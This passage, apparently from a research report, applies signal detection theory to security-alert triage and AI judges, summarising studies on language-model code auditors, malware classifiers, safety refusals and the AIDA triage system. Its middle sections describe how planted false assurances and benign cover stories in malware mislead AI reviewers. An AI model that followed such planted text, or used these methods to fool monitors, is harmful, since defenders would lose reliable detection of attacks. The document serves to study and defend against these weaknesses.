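An attacker can also fake signs of guilt to use up reviewers' time. In the earlier example, a company's analysts could review 300 alerts a month. They found 22 attacks by reviewing all 100 alerts in the group with an 18% probability of harm and half of the group with a 2% probability. If an attacker triggers 900 harmless alerts that look like those in the 18% group, that group will contain 1,000 alerts, of which 18 (1.8%) are harmful. The analysts will then find about five attacks if they still review that group first, or six if they switch to the 2% group.

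The decoys push the likelihood ratio of an alarm towards 1, just as forged work orders do for a sign of innocence. Possible forgery is therefore a reason to discount easily faked evidence of harm as well. A strict rule for clearing makes the decoys more effective, because each one stays open until someone finds good evidence that it is benign. At $20 a review, 900 decoys would cost the company $18,000. The attacker runs a risk, since a tenfold rise in one type of alert might prompt an investigation.

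### False assurances in code review

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models are as wary of false evidence that code is safe as they are of false evidence that it is vulnerable. They used 916 pairs of functions, or short units of code, written in C and C++. Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and the same function after a programmer had fixed it. A model read one function at a time and called it vulnerable or safe. Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI performed 16,572 of these audits.

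A static analyser supplied notes on each function, listing which safety checks were present and which were missing. The researchers kept the code the same and changed the notes. In the false-assurance condition, the notes on a vulnerable function listed the missing check as present. In the false-alarm condition, the notes on a fixed function listed a check as missing when it was present. The researchers also tested the models on the same functions with true notes about the same operations, to separate the effect of false notes from the effect of having notes at all.

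Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points over showing no notes, which could be chance. With false assurances, deepseek-chat detected 64% of 83 vulnerable functions, down from 75% with true notes. In a later test of seven other models, four showed significant losses of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any configuration. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of fixed functions, compared with 67% with true notes, apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check.

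Accuracy can be a poor measure of how much a model defers to the notes. A model that already calls nearly every function vulnerable has little room to move when it sees a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe verdict | false assurance) − P(safe verdict | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable verdict | false alarm) − P(vulnerable verdict | true notes)

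asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

A positive asymmetry means the model follows false assurances more than false alarms. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they fixed their hypothesis and analysis before testing the seven other models. The mean asymmetry for those seven was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). On average, false assurances increased safe verdicts by 11 points, while false alarms reduced vulnerable verdicts by 6. The one model without a positive asymmetry, Kimi K2.6, labeled most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

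In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. One possible reason is that assurances are harder to refute. A single check is enough to refute an alarm, but refuting an assurance means establishing that no such check exists. To test this, the researchers asked the model to verify each claim separately. It then refuted 79% of false alarms and 76% of false assurances, so most of the difference seems to come from whether the model verifies a claim at all.

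Difficulty may still explain some of it. Among 57 pairs tested both ways, deepseek-chat refuted every false claim about 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. It also wrongly rejected 45% of true warnings, so its resistance to false alarms partly reflects a tendency to reject warnings in general.

Instructions to be more careful did not reliably solve the problem. The most promising one presented each assurance as a claim to verify. It raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions researchers had used to select the instruction. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

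Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. The model first checked every claim against the code, then audited the function in a second call that included a list of the claims the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the notes were true. Alibaba's qwen-plus gained only 6 points under false assurances and lost 5 when the notes were true, and both changes could be chance.

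The models judged each function without seeing the code that called it or the other functions it used. Most also ran without extended reasoning. A reviewer with access to the whole program might catch more false assurances, but would also meet some that are harder to check. The instructions described the notes as exact for the function's own code, which gave the models some reason to trust them. But the same description covered the alarms, so it cannot easily explain the asymmetry.

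### Benign stories in malware

Attackers can also supply false assurances, like those from the tool in *Trusting the Tool*, when the reviewer has to read something they wrote. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) added false accounts of a legitimate purpose to malicious programs without changing what the programs did. Language models then assessed information extracted from the files. The main test used 35 Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly classified as malicious in their original form.

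With the false account added, Gemini called 30 of the 35 files benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none benign, but they gave 25 and 15 files, respectively, a verdict short of malicious, usually "suspicious". Those two numbers may overstate the effect because the researchers selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other models might have rated some of them only suspicious without the false account. The attack was less effective on Linux programs, where Gemini called 16 of 40 benign and the other two models again called none benign.

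Text that directly told Gemini to change its verdict did not get it to label any of the 35 files benign, but planted explanations still misled it.

Choi and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt, in which they warned Gemini that an attacker could control the text in a file and told it to verify any claim in a file about the file itself. Benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 (82.9%) to 15 (42.9%). If Gemini cleared 95% of legitimate programs with either prompt, and every attacker added a false account, a benign verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 without the defence and 0.45 with it. Even with the defence, a benign verdict would lower an 18% probability of harm only to about 9%.

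The researchers therefore recommend that software outside the model check a file's provenance. It could test whether the file carries a valid digital signature from the company it names, then report to the model whether the file's claimed origin is verified, unverified or contradicted. The researchers did not test a full version of such a system. They tested only malicious programs, so their results cannot show how often the defensive prompt would make a model reject a harmless program's accurate description of itself.

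### Evidence that the suspect does not control

These results favour clearing alerts on evidence from sources the suspect does not control. In the alert about repeated logins to a mail account, an analyst could email the employee to ask whether the logins were hers, but an intruder who controls the mailbox could answer. If the analyst received a "yes" in 90% of benign cases and 70% of harmful ones, a "yes" would lower an 18% probability of harm only to about 15%.

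The analyst could instead call the employee at the phone number in the company's staff records. If the employee says "yes" in 90% of benign cases and in 2% of harmful ones, where the employee is perhaps mistaken, a "yes" lowers the probability of harm to about 0.5%. If a search that detects 80% of harmful cases then finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.1%, below the 0.2% threshold.

An independent source must also confirm the right fact. The companies that issued certificates to phishing sites were independent of the thieves, but they confirmed only who controlled a domain name. Likewise, a manager's approval of maintenance does not establish that particular logins were part of it. An intruder may also gain control of a once-independent source, for example by breaking into the system that stores work orders.

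The rule is hardest on honest people whose only evidence is their own account. A contractor who works alone has no manager to confirm what he was doing, and a new employee has no history of similar activity. Suppose 980 alerts are benign, and 98 of them involve people with no independent evidence. If the company clears the other 882, its false-alarm rate is 10% overall but 100% for this group.

Employers on Freelancer.com appear to have relied more on workers' reputation scores as cover letters became less informative. The correlation between callbacks and those scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers, though they found no change in overall hiring. Evidence that is hard to fake may also be uninformative. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' observable characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about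 3% of the variation in ability.

A lack of independent evidence should not count against someone who could not have had any. If contractors who work alone lack such evidence whether or not they are attackers, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The absence may mean more if the person could have produced evidence and chose not to.

Ignoring assurances would waste information too. When Liu and Gao removed them from the notes, deepseek-chat's detection rate for vulnerable functions fell by 10 percentage points in the cases where the notes were true and did not improve in the cases where the assurances would have been false.

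Analysts can make better use of a person's account by treating it as a list of things to check. If a contractor says a backup script caused the repeated logins to a mail server, the analyst can look for the script on the machine where it should be running and compare its schedule with the server's log. An intruder could give the same explanation, but it would pass those checks only if he had also planted a script with a matching schedule.

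## Where language models set their own threshold

A company can calculate that it should flag any alert with more than a 0.2% probability of harm, but a language model that judges the alerts may apply a different threshold. The model's threshold depends on its training and can shift when someone rewords its instructions or attaches an explanation to a case. If the model starts catching more attacks, it may have become better at recognizing them, or it may just be flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides separate measures for these two changes.

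### Discriminability and criterion

The theory assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful cases give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge flags any case whose evidence exceeds a bar. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. Two rates are enough to calculate both:

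d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge with a d' of 0 cannot tell harmful cases from benign ones. The value of c is negative if the judge leans towards flagging and positive if it leans towards clearing.

Suppose a model flags 84% of harmful alerts and 16% of benign ones. A programmer could tell it to clear an alert only with strong evidence, or leave its instructions unchanged and give it a second log to read.

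| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 16% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Stricter instruction | 7% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Second log | 7% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

Both changes cut misses to 7%. The instruction lowers the threshold for flagging, which nearly doubles the false alarms, whereas the second log makes harmful and benign alerts easier to tell apart and so reduces both errors. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign alerts, the instruction would lower accuracy from 84% to 81%, even though the model distinguishes them as well as before.

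For any fixed d', the possible pairs of error rates lie on a single curve, and moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms. Anyone proposing a stricter rule for clearing should therefore check whether it raises d'. If it doesn't, the rule only moves the threshold. That may be worth doing if the threshold was in the wrong place, but changing a cut-off score might achieve the same result with less effort.

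Discriminability (d') also determines how many false alarms a strict rule produces. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is e raised to the power c × d', where c is the criterion, so the best criterion is the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio divided by d'. For the alert with an 18% prior, the required ratio was about 1/110. A model with a d' of 2 should therefore have a criterion of about −2.3, at which it flags 91% of benign alerts. With a d' of 3 it would flag 53%, and with a d' of 4 it would flag 20%. The miss rate is about 0.1% or lower in each case.

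### Instructions that ask for caution

Developers often try to make a model more careful by telling it to be, as AIDA's prompts do. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how such instructions affect whether models refuse harmful requests. They gave 13 models harmful and harmless requests under 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message. A refusal counted as a flag. The prompts set eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harm. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a fallback for uncertain cases.

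Every model refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts, with an average criterion (c) of 0.30 compared with 0.55. The priority set by the prompt also affected d', which was 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. That gap is nearly as large as the shift in c, but most differences in d' were not significant, and their direction varied between models. After allowing for the model and the level of detail, the priority explained 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% in d'.

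More detailed wording lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44, and adding a fallback lowered it to 0.36, while d' did not change significantly. At those average values, a model goes from refusing about 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones to refusing 80% and 5.8%. Refusals rose even though many of the fallbacks told the model to ask a question when in doubt.

The choice of model made a much bigger difference to d', which ranged from about 1 to 3 among the ten models that received all 850 requests. Inference costs limited GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 30 requests each, so their individual scores are rough. The main pattern still held when the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests. The researchers counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so the analysis measures how models acted on harmful requests, and a model may recognize more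 of them than it refuses.

Telling a model to be cautious can also make its judgments worse. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well small models' probabilities for their own trivia answers separated right answers from wrong ones. A conservative prompt moved the criterion, or threshold, by at most 0.11 and lowered discriminability, the measure of that separation, by 0.11 to 0.25.

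### Explanations that come with a case

The material attached to a case can shift a model's threshold without anyone intending it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models use customer reviews to check whether recommended restaurants met a user's requirements, such as French food in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. Half of the recommendations met every requirement, and half violated exactly one. For each violation, the reviews included one that revealed it.

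The researchers varied only the trace, an account of how the recommending model had supposedly reached its answer. The longest trace included a claim that the model had double-checked the requirement that a wrong recommendation violated. The table shows the results when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

| Trace | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
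| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed steps | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed steps and claimed double-check | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The longer traces led the overseers to reject much more correct work but did not hide errors from them. Most of the increase came from three open-weight models. One of these, Qwen3-Next, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points.

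The steady d' is weaker evidence than it looks. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z-score, so the researchers used a standard correction that depends on the number of trials. The overseers were also already catching nearly every error, so any improvement would have been hard to detect.

In about 60% of the false alarms in these trials, the overseer's output said that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this objection and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Even with the names added, longer traces made the three open models reject more correct work, with Gemma 3's rejection rate rising from 5% to 30%.

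In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated missing evidence as a fault, rejecting a recommendation because no review confirmed that the restaurant met some requirement. These rejections rose from about 60 to about 170 once the reviews had names, perhaps because overseers had previously objected to the names instead in some of these cases. The overseers were in effect demanding affirmative evidence before clearing anything, although their instructions told them only to check claims against the evidence.

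Chen and colleagues calculate that, when half of the recommendations are wrong, the detailed trace is worth its extra false alarms only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio in the running example is 499, well above that threshold. But the detailed trace led to only about four fewer misses in 285 judgments, so the true break-even ratio could be very different. The experiment also didn't include hidden errors, which a confident trace might make harder to notice.

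Explanations moved the threshold the other way in an experiment with images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge the same answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, both with and without an explanation.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
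| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations moved the average criterion by about 0.4 towards acceptance. The average d' rose by less than 0.1, which could be chance. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as a plain justification. Vague filler slightly increased rejections, and an explanation written for a different question increased them a lot. The shift towards acceptance therefore seems to require text that supports the particular answer.

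The two experiments differ in ways that might explain their opposite results. The restaurant traces mostly listed checks, each giving the overseer another claim to confirm, while the image explanations gave reasons for an answer. The review that exposed an error was also in plain text, whereas the image judge had to find the contrary evidence in a picture. Neither study tested which difference matters. The code-reviewing models in *Trusting the Tool* behaved more like the image judges, tending to follow false assurances.

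Cai and colleagues also told ten of the judges to decide conservatively. On average, this instruction raised the share of wrong answers they rejected by a quarter, compared with explanations alone. The share rose by 22.7 percentage points for one Gemma model, but one InternVL model rejected slightly fewer wrong answers than before. A company would have to test such an instruction on its own model and cases.

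### The bar a model starts with

Whether a model needs more caution depends on where its threshold already is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two small models on a test of when to use a software tool. Gemma 2 scored 65% and Phi-3.5-mini scored 64%, but Gemma rarely used the tool and Phi used it most of the time. An instruction to act less would help Phi and make Gemma worse.

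To compare models on a common scale, the researchers wrote 1,880 questions about whether a physical action is wise. A rule calculates how much closer the action would bring a situation to normal:

evidence score = |state before| − |state after|

A very dry room has a state of −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to 0, for a score of +2, while a dehumidifier that removes 3 brings it to −5, for a score of −3. The correct answer is "yes" when the score is positive. The slope of a model's "yes" rate against the score measures its discriminability, and the score at which the fitted rate crosses 50% is its criterion.

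The researchers could determine a criterion for 21 of the 44 models in the main comparison, and 18 of those answered "yes" less often than they should have. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. A company that installs an update could therefore shift its threshold substantially without changing its prompt.

Some of this reluctance came from a preference for the word "no". The researchers reversed the question by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant the model should act. Comparing the two wordings showed that the preference explained most of the reluctance in four of 16 models. A triage model with the same preference could clear too many alerts when asked whether each one is harmful, and flag too many when asked whether each one is safe to close.

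Dong and colleagues could also shift a model's threshold directly, by adding a fixed adjustment to its internal activity or by training it to imitate the adjusted version. Training to imitate the adjusted version did not significantly change discriminability. Making models more willing to act raised accuracy in those that had been too reluctant and usually lowered it in those that had been too eager. Training on correct answers improved discriminability and raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 percentage points, but that gain did not carry over reliably to other tests.

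The adjustment reduced accuracy in only one of 25 comparisons when the researchers used 50 labelled examples to choose its direction and size. Adding a constant to the score of one answer worked about as well. This is a promising way to set a triage model's threshold, although a random sample of 50 alerts might contain very few attacks.

A model could also adjust its own threshold if told how common attacks are. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by asking models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Models without assistant training responded less to a stated base rate than Bayes' rule requires, and most models with assistant training responded more. If triage models also overreact, telling them that attacks are rare will make them clear too many cases.

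In Laubrock's study, the models' answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round, giving a d' below zero, an error that changing the threshold cannot fix. Simple classifiers could still separate the texts using the models' internal states.

### What a stated confidence of 90% means

Some systems ask a model how confident it is and clear an alert only if its stated confidence is high enough. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Nothing guarantees this, because the model generates "90%" as text, like the rest of its answer.

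*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated internal information about their accuracy, but that it is almost unrelated to the internal signal behind their stated confidence.

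Larger models vary in how accurate their stated probabilities are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) tested 15 of them using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. For comparison, someone who was right a quarter of the time and always said 25% would score 0.1875.

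Suppose a company clears an alert only if the model is at least 99% confident that it is benign. The model has a d' of 2 and a c of 0, and 18% of alerts are harmful, so about 4% of the alerts it calls benign are actually harmful. If the model reports 99% confidence for all of these alerts, the rule clears every one, at four times the 1% risk the company intended to accept. Raising the requirement to 99.5% would send them all to an analyst. The running example's threshold of 0.2% requires 99.8% confidence, which a model that answers in whole percentages cannot express.

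The company can use labelled alerts to correct the model's probabilities. If 4% of the alerts marked 99% likely to be benign turn out to be attacks, it should read that 99% as 96%. This correction makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't improve the model's ability to tell attacks from benign alerts. Since 82% of the company's alerts are benign, a program that gave every alert an 82% chance of being benign would be perfectly calibrated but useless for triage.

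A cut-off works only if confidence drops when the model is wrong. In the restaurant experiment, Gemma 3's average reported confidence was 76% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91% when it correctly accepted one, so a cut-off could have sent some cases to a person. Qwen3-Next's averages were nearly the same, at 94.4% and 94.9%.

A correction may also fail on new kinds of alert. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A correction based on routine alerts could therefore leave the model overconfident about unusual ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats transferring a correction from one subject to another as a separate source of failure, which can arise even if nobody is trying to fool the model.

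Better prompts can make newer models' stated confidence more accurate. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, warned models that they had been overconfident and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. This cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's average calibration error on fact-checking tasks from 8.9% to 3.8%, though older models lost accuracy with the same prompt. An error of 3.8 percentage points is still far too large for a rule that depends on the difference between 99% and 99.8%.

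### When the curves have different spreads

The formulas for d' and c assume that the evidence varies equally among harmful and benign cases. If it doesn't, moving the threshold can look like a change in the ability to tell the two apart. Suppose the benign curve has a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful curve has a standard deviation of 1.67 and a centre 2.5 units higher. With the threshold one unit above the benign centre, the hit rate is 82%, the false-alarm rate is 16%, and the calculated d' is 1.9. Lowering the threshold to the benign centre changes the rates to 93% and 50%, and d' falls to 1.5, although the curves have not changed.

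Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at many thresholds tests the assumption of equal spreads, which would give a line with a slope of 1. In Cacioli's trivia experiment, the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. That experiment covered three small models judging their own answers, so the slopes for security alerts could differ.

One remedy is to include the slope, s, in the measure of discriminability:

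d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

In the example, s is 0.6 and d_a is about 1.8 at both positions of the bar. Another remedy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It makes no assumption about the shape of the curves but needs graded scores. The two remedies can rank models differently. On Cacioli's trivia questions, Mistral had a higher d_a than Llama 3 (1.97 against 1.39) but a lower AUC (0.71 against 0.77), and Mistral's d_a depended heavily on how the analysis grouped the scores.

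Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that their curves assume equal spreads. If the true slope were 0.6, the shift in criterion from their vague prompts to their prompts with a fallback would by itself have lowered the calculated d' by about 0.07. Instead, d' rose by 0.05, so the more detailed prompts may have improved the judging slightly. Dong and colleagues have better evidence that only the threshold changed, because AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value on all five outside tests where they could measure it.

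If a change reduces both misses and false alarms on the same cases by more than chance would explain, judgment has improved. This holds without any assumption about the spreads, because moving the threshold alone cannot reduce both.

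## What happened when security triage raised the bar for clearing

First-tier analysts in a security operations center look up the machine, account and surrounding activity for each alert, then either close it or pass it to a more senior colleague. Many alerts are benign triggers, meaning the detection rule matched correctly but the activity is legitimate, such as a company scanning its own network. Analysts usually need local knowledge to recognize these, so requiring better evidence to clear an alert partly means requiring more local knowledge.

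### How analysts clear benign alerts

Analysts often clear benign alerts correctly without being able to explain why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at one security operations center in German-speaking Europe. They built six cases from the center's past alarms, four benign and two harmful, and gave the analysts their usual tools and 30 minutes to judge all six and write down their reasons. The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right (83%) but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60.

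One benign case was a scheduled vulnerability scan. All 12 analysts cleared it, and eight explained it properly, using the scanner's identifier and the company's database of machines. In another case, a firewall rule for software developers had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts cleared it, but only one explained why. Some confirmed that they had relied on a sense that the activity was normal.

These results allow a rough estimate of how a strict rule would affect human triage. Analysts correctly cleared the four benign cases 41 times and gave a valid explanation for 14 of those clearances. If the center had required a valid explanation for every clearance, the other 27 would have become false alarms. The rule would also have blocked all four clearances of harmful cases, because none had a valid explanation. That is about seven extra false alarms for each attack caught, which is worthwhile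 if a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm.

The time limit probably made the explanations worse, and analysts might get better at justifying clearances if they had to do it every time. Many complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. Moosmann and colleagues suggest that the analysts had trouble finding and filtering it under time pressure.

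### Five methods that cleared too many attacks

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test how well language models do the same job. The benchmark replays four days of recorded logs that include a multi-stage attack. A system receives one alert at a time, chooses what to search for in the logs, then escalates or closes the alert. The test set has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) relate to the attack.

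The researchers tried five common ways of using a language model, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then decides.
- ReAct makes up to five searches, choosing each one in light of the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising its verdict.

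The counts below follow from the rates in the study.

| Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) | Share of alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 8.5% |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 14.0% |
| CoVe | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |

Every method missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the simplest one missed the fewest. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models were available by the time of the study, so these miss rates may not apply to newer models.

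The methods were much more likely to clear an attack when their searches found nothing. ReAct cleared 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. None of the methods checked whether it had searched enough.

By the study's counts, the model cleared 1,148 alerts across the five methods without finding any records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks. That is almost the same as the 18% probability of attack the model started from, so the empty searches had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave no reason to clear an alert. When at least one search had returned records, only about 9% of clearances were wrong.

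The methods did not investigate more thoroughly before clearing an alert than before escalating it. The average number of searches before a clearance was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation. Four of the five methods made fewer searches that returned records before clearing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before a clearance and 1.24 before an escalation.

Asking the model to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by turning clearances into false alarms. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, mostly by clearing attacks the model had already caught. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without finding new records, so it was usually reinterpreting evidence it already had.

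### How AIDA reaches a verdict

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to these failures. It divides the work among four roles, three of which use a language model:

1. The Strategist reads the alert, requests up to five searches and commits itself to a proposed verdict, citing the evidence for it. If it uses up its searches, it must propose a verdict from what it has.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches. It records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run, in a ledger that no role can overwrite.
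3. The Adversary sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that a particular missing piece of evidence could change it. It cannot run searches of its own.
4. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection. It either gives the final verdict or names the missing evidence and orders another round. After three rounds it must decide.

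For example, the Strategist proposed with 95% confidence that the alert about seven logins to a mail account be escalated, because the logins looked automated. The Adversary objected that the logs held no sign of an attack and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge cleared the alert because it considered the account's login history complete enough, although nobody had confirmed that a mail program was responsible.

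The instructions for all three language-model roles set a higher bar for clearing. AIDA's stated rule is that clearing an alert requires affirmative benign evidence or a sufficiently complete investigation. The Judge's written instructions are looser, because they also allow a clearance when the alert itself contains no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or unusual behaviour. Such a clearance rests only on a failure to find signs of harm and may involve no search.

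AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, more than any of the five methods. Since 18% of the alerts in the test were attacks, no system could have escalated fewer than that without missing some. AIDA escalated 95 more alerts than Direct-Prompt, and 84 of those were attacks. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for Direct-Prompt.

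AIDA also searched more before clearing than before escalating, averaging 4.79 searches versus 2.27, a ratio of 2.11. Among searches that returned records, the ratio was 1.44.

A stricter rule that only moved the threshold would have produced many more false alarms. One such rule, which clears an alert only if all five earlier methods cleared it, can be tested on the study's own results.

| Rule for clearing | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | Share of alerts escalated |
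|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt clears it | 91 | 1 | 10.8% |
| All five methods clear it | 26 | 143 | 27.4% |
| AIDA clears it | 7 | 12 | 18.4% |

AIDA missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the unanimous rule. Compared with Direct-Prompt, it required less evidence to flag and was better at telling attacks from harmless activity. By the standard formulas, the criterion was about 0.2 for AIDA and 1.4 for Direct-Prompt, and discriminability (d') was about 4.1 for AIDA and 3.3 for Direct-Prompt, though Direct-Prompt's d' depends on a single false alarm.

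### Where AIDA's improvement came from

The stricter rule for clearing could explain the improvement, but AIDA also differs from the other methods in its roles, instructions and handling of searches. Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA without some of its roles on 300 alerts, 54 of which were attacks.

| Roles that use a language model | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
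|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system missed as many attacks as the Strategist working alone and used more than five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), but it raised fewer false alarms. Only the Judge made a statistically significant difference to the overall score. None of these tests removed the stricter rule for clearing. A test of that rule would keep the roles and searches the same and delete only the instructions that make clearing harder.

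In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, each time turning a proposed escalation into a clearance. All 31 decisions were correct. Without them, AIDA would have raised 43 false alarms instead of 12 and missed the same seven attacks. The Judge therefore improved the results by enforcing the rule that flagging requires concrete evidence. It never blocked a clearance or ordered a second round of searches.

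The stricter rule for clearing could have reduced misses only through the Strategist. The Strategist's instructions describe clearing as the higher-stakes decision, which may be why it searched longer before proposing a clearance. But the alerts could also explain the difference. Most of the attack alerts were for scans of a web server, and the alert text may have been enough to show what was happening, so the Strategist could stop early. It would take longer on a harmless login whose alert contained no such clue.

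Better searching is another likely cause. With each of the five earlier methods, 97 to 208 of the 225 attack investigations had at least one search that returned nothing. With AIDA, only ten did, and every attack investigation found some records. The Strategist is instructed to try other search terms and time windows when a search finds little, and the Executor checks each request and retries searches that fail for temporary reasons. These measures could also help a system that required equal evidence for both verdicts.

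The instructions also cover the kind of attack that dominates the benchmark. They state that the alert itself is often the only evidence of a scan or single-step event, and that a lack of related events does not make such an alert benign. The researchers adjusted the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four-day scenario, so the advice may suit this scenario better than others, even though they didn't test on those alerts.

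The same instructions also produced very different thresholds in different models. On the 300 alerts, Gemma 4 31B missed no attacks but raised 31 false alarms, while GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attacks and raised five. Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 of the 54 attacks. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, had the same error counts as GPT-4.1. A written requirement for stronger evidence therefore doesn't guarantee a particular standard of proof, because models apply it differently.

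### What the benchmark can measure

Two of the monitoring software's detection rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither produced any benign alerts in the test set. Both respond to web requests that the server rejected as invalid. A program that flagged every alert from those two rules and cleared the rest would miss five attack alerts and raise no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, would be about 0.99, compared with 0.958 for AIDA.

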